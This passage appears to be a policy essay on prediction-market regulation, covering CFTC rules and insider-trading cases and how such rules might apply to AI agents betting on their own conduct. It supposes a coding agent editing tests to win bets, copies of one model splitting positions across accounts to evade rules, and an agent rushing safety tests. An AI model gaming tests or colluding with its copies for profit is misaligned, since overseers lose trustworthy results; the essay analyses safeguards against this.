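Federal law addresses control less directly. In February 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges, published an advisory on insider trading. Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026) explains that trading on an outcome one can influence, or trading on confidential information in breach of a duty, can violate exchange rules, federal law or both. Someone who bets on their own free choice may not owe anyone such a duty, so the exchanges' rules probably prohibit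 these bets more clearly than federal law does.

The CFTC also regulates which contracts an exchange can offer. In March 2026, its staff asked exchanges to consider whether some sports contracts are easier to manipulate than others. The staff's examples, quoted in Morgan Lewis' *CFTC and Division of Market Oversight Issue Two Releases on Prediction Markets* (2026), include contracts that depend on an injury or on "the action of a single individual or a small group of individuals". In June, the agency proposed a rule that disfavored what it called discrete-action contracts, according to Freewritings' *Sports Speculation and the Public Interest* (2026).

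The CFTC approved its final rule on prediction markets on December 4, 2026, and the rule takes effect 60 days after official publication. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) describes a two-step test. The agency first decides whether a contract involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful conduct. If it does, the agency weighs the risks of manipulation and inside information against benefits such as hedging, and can forbid the contract. Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026) notes that a contract counts as involving one of these activities only if the activity determines how the contract settles. In 2024, the agency had proposed to automatically ban all contracts involving these activities.

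This test probably wouldn't cover a contract on whether a coding agent edits a test file, because editing a test isn't normally illegal, but it might cover one on whether the agent breaks into another company's computers. Exchanges also have a general duty not to list contracts that are easy to manipulate, and a single act by a single agent is among the easiest events to manipulate.

Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* quotes the underlying statute's definition of an "excluded commodity", which includes events only if they are "beyond the control of the parties to the relevant contract". Read literally, this definition could cover a contract on test editing while strangers hold it, but not once the agent buys it. But the statute's separate definition of a swap, quoted in the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), covers payments that depend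 on an event with potential economic consequences. The quoted wording doesn't require the event to be beyond anyone's control, so an agent's influence wouldn't necessarily put the contract outside the CFTC's authority.

### Information, control or both

Recent cases show that people with inside information about an event often have little control over it. In July 2026, CBS News' *White House teleprompter operator allegedly made nearly $100,000 on Kalshi bets* (2026) reported on an employee who had allegedly bet on the State of the Union address and other speeches by President Trump. Kalshi noticed suspicious activity on the account, investigated it and referred the case to federal regulators. Allyn (2026), in *Officials probe whether White House teleprompter operator profited off Trump's words*, called it the first known investigation of suspected insider trading on a prediction market from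 inside the White House. If the allegations are true, the operator could profit because he knew what the president was about to read, even though he had little say over the words.

At the end of an earnings call in October 2025, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following a prediction market on what the company would say during the call. He then recited "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3", which settled bets on those words. About $84,000 was at stake on Kalshi and Polymarket. There is no sign that Armstrong had placed a bet, so a rule against insider trading would not have stopped him. An AI agent that learns people have bet on its behavior could also settle their bets without placing one of its own.

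*CFTC Plants the Flag on Regulating Prediction Markets* (Mikuta, 2026) describes a candidate for governor of California who traded about $200 on his own candidacy, an event he had some control over, and posted about it on social media. Kalshi's compliance team contacted him the same day, according to the CFTC advisory reproduced in Mondo Visione's *CFTC Enforcement Division Issues Prediction Markets Advisory* (2026). Kalshi later banned him for five years. A candidate can guarantee a loss by withdrawing but can't guarantee a win, and a coding agent has similarly one-sided control over whether it passes a task.

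The advisory paired this case with one about a video editor who had traded contracts on the YouTube channel he worked for. Katten's *Know the Outcome?* distinguishes traders who could control the outcome from those who only knew it, though an editor might have a little control and a little knowledge.

| Person | Inside information | Control of the outcome | Had a bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleprompter operator | Yes, allegedly | Very little | Yes, allegedly |
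| Coinbase's chief executive | Yes, about his own plans | Complete, for the words he recited | No sign of one |
| Candidate for governor | Some, about his own campaign | Partial | Yes |
| Video editor | Yes | Perhaps some | Yes |

The argument for letting informed people trade is that they make prices more accurate. According to Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Request for Comment and Staff Advisory on Prediction Markets*, the CFTC asked the public to weigh this benefit against manipulation and unfairness. The benefit is less clear when the trader controls the event. Hanke and Koppl (2026), in *Big Players ravage prediction markets*, argue that markets work well for the weather, which no trader can influence, but that if central bankers could bet on interest rates, smaller traders would study the bankers instead of the economy.

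This objection is weaker for a market on an AI system's conduct, because the company wants to know the system's intentions. The more serious problem is that the bets can change those intentions.

### What AI agents may already do

AI agents can already trade on prediction markets for their users. On September 23, 2026, the investing app Public announced agents that trade on Kalshi. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, explains that a user describes a strategy and the agent turns it into rules, such as buying a contract when its price falls to a certain level. The user must approve the rules, which then run as fixed code, and the agent can't trade outside them.

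An agent has little opportunity to bet on itself under this design, because it can't decide mid-task to buy a contract on the task's outcome. A user could still approve a strategy that trades on an AI company's next release. Kalshi and Polymarket also let customers connect their own trading software, which could include an agent that chooses its trades freely.

Neither platform appears to have a rule specifically for AI agents that bet on their own conduct or their developers' releases, and the CFTC doesn't appear to have one either. The general rules cover some of these cases. A developer's employee who bets on a release date has information about the outcome, influence over it, or both, and asking an agent to place the bet shouldn't change that. A contractor that bets on its own coding agent can influence the outcome because it writes the agent's instructions.

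Kalshi's definition is harder to apply to a customer of Public whose trading agent runs on the same model as the coding agent. The definition refers to persons, and the customer has no influence over the coding agent. But the trading agent might predict the coding agent unusually well, and the two might act alike without communicating. If "indirect" influence included this kind of similarity, Kalshi would have to exclude everyone who trades using that model. Otherwise, copies of the model could bet on what one of them was about to do.

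### A complete ban

The simplest rule for AI systems would copy baseball's and forbid an agent to bet on anything it can influence. This would protect the event from manipulation and other traders from an opponent who can decide the result. It would also avoid arguments about whether a particular bet encourages good behavior. But it would rule out harmless bets too, such as an agent's small bet on its own honesty.

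The ban must define who counts as the agent. A baseball player is one person, but the instance that trades and the instance that edits the tests may be separate copies of one model. The copies that do the work, their operator and the developer all have control over the result, so the reason for the ban applies to all of them. An unrelated user's copy is more like the teleprompter operator, since it may be able to predict the result but can't cause it. An exchange could treat that copy as a trader with an informational advantage and judge separately whether the advantage is fair.

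Enforcement would also be difficult. Kalshi can screen for politicians because their names are public, and it can punish a candidate by excluding him for years. A five-year ban wouldn't affect an AI instance that finishes its work an hour later, so the penalty has to fall on the account's owner. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that a new rule will make exchanges collect data on traders' identities, with the new reporting system starting on January 29, 2027. But the same model can still run two accounts with different owners, and the owners' names won't reveal this.

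### Bets only on good conduct

A second possibility is to follow company law and horse racing, and let an agent bet only that it will behave well. The coding agent could buy contracts that pay if it leaves the tests alone, but not ones that pay if it edits them. This removes the profit in failing on purpose, as does a payment that rewards success more than failure. Letting agents bet this way would conflict with Kalshi's current rule, which bars anyone with influence over the outcome from betting on either side.

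The rule works only if one outcome is clearly better. Shareholders generally want the share price to rise, and a client doesn't want the agent to edit tests. But it makes no difference to most people whether a chief executive says "Web3", and an early release of a new model may be good for its developer but bad for its users. If a developer's agent had bet on an early release, it would have a reason to rush the safety tests.

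Copies make the rule easy to evade unless the exchange adds up their positions. Suppose one copy holds 100 contracts that each pay $1 if no tests are edited, and another copy, trading under a different name, holds 300 that each pay $1 if a test is edited. The first copy obeys the rule, but together they receive $200 more if one of them edits a test. The ban on short selling by executives also covers indirect sales, such as those made through a relative, but regulators can identify an executive's relatives more easily than an exchange can identify copies of an AI system.

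Baseball's objection to bets on winning also applies, because the agent may work harder on the tasks it has bet on than on the others. The client could reduce this problem by requiring the same stake on every task, so that the agent can't choose where to bet.

### Disclosure and delay

An agent could instead trade freely as long as it disclosed its positions. Other traders would then know they were betting against the agent that decides the outcome, and the engineers who supervise it could watch for attempts to win the bet. Company law keeps the ban on short sales and uses disclosure to support it.

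A deadline of two business days for disclosing trades suits an executive, whose plans usually take months to affect the share price. A coding agent could buy a contract, edit a file and collect its winnings within a minute. So it would have to disclose each order before the trade, and the exchange would have to give other traders time to respond. Few of them would then sell it a contract that pays out if it misbehaves, so disclosure would work much like a ban on such bets.

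The six-month rule could be a better model than the reporting rule. If an agent must give up any profit from buying and then selling within a set period, it has less to gain from betting briefly on its own good conduct and selling before it misbehaves. The period should depend on how long misconduct takes to come to light, because the agent can do months of human work in a day.

### A limit on the stake

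A limit on the stake is meant to make steering the outcome unprofitable. Suppose that editing a test would cost the agent $40 on average in penalties and lost work. Once the agent has bought contracts that pay $1 each if it edits a test, the purchase price is spent either way, so editing a test earns it $1 per contract. With a limit of 39 contracts, it could earn at most $39, so it would do better not to edit the test.

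The limit has to apply to the possible winnings, not to the amount paid. At 5 cents each, the 39 contracts cost $1.95, so a $10 limit on the amount paid would let the agent buy 200 contracts and gain $160 by editing a test. The limit also has to cover all copies of the agent combined. A thousand copies holding 39 contracts each would together gain $39,000 from one edit, which would still cost $40.

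The rules for people don't exempt such bets just because the stakes are small. Kalshi punished the candidate for governor even though he traded only about $200. One reason may be that an exchange can't easily tell how much someone would gain or lose by changing an outcome. A company that runs an internal market could estimate this better for its own agent. An outside exchange would have to estimate it for each agent and each contract, in a market where, according to Gayed, 1.55 million accounts traded sports contracts in December 2025 alone.

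### Stakes held by the operator

The last option is to let only the operator hold a stake and to treat the agent as a tool. The account then has an owner who can pay fines and be taken to court, which solves part of the ownership problem. Public's service already works roughly this way, since the customer approves the strategy and owns the position.

Excluding an agent from the market doesn't solve the problem of control if its operator can still bet on the agent's conduct. The operator is in the position of a baseball manager who bets on his team's games, and may find it easier to influence the result. It might only have to change a sentence in the agent's instructions, while a manager has to persuade players to lose. The reasons for excluding the agent therefore apply to the operator as well.

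These rules apply less to a bond that an operator posts directly with a client. Nobody outside the contract loses if the operator makes its agent behave, and the client wants the operator to use its control for that purpose. The bond is closer to a builder's guarantee than to a bet on an exchange. US regulators said in 2012 that they wouldn't treat customary commercial agreements as swaps, although the legal definition of a swap is so broad that it might seem to cover such guarantees. It is less clear how regulators would treat a deposit that a software agent posts for itself on a blockchain.

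### When the developer can change the bettor

A developer can retrain or replace a model while bets on its behavior are still open, whereas a sports club can bench a player but can't quickly change the player's character. Employees who know about a planned update have inside information, and those who decide what it contains have control. A ban that covered only the agent and its operator would miss both groups.

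An update can also make a bet unfair to an agent that did nothing wrong. Suppose an agent stakes money on a month without test edits, and its developer releases a new version on the 15th that edits tests more often. The agent's stake would then depend on the behavior of a system that didn't make the bet. The contract could name a particular version and settle early when the developer replaces it, using the results up to that day. Refunding everyone would be worse, because a developer about to lose its bet could get its money back by releasing an update.
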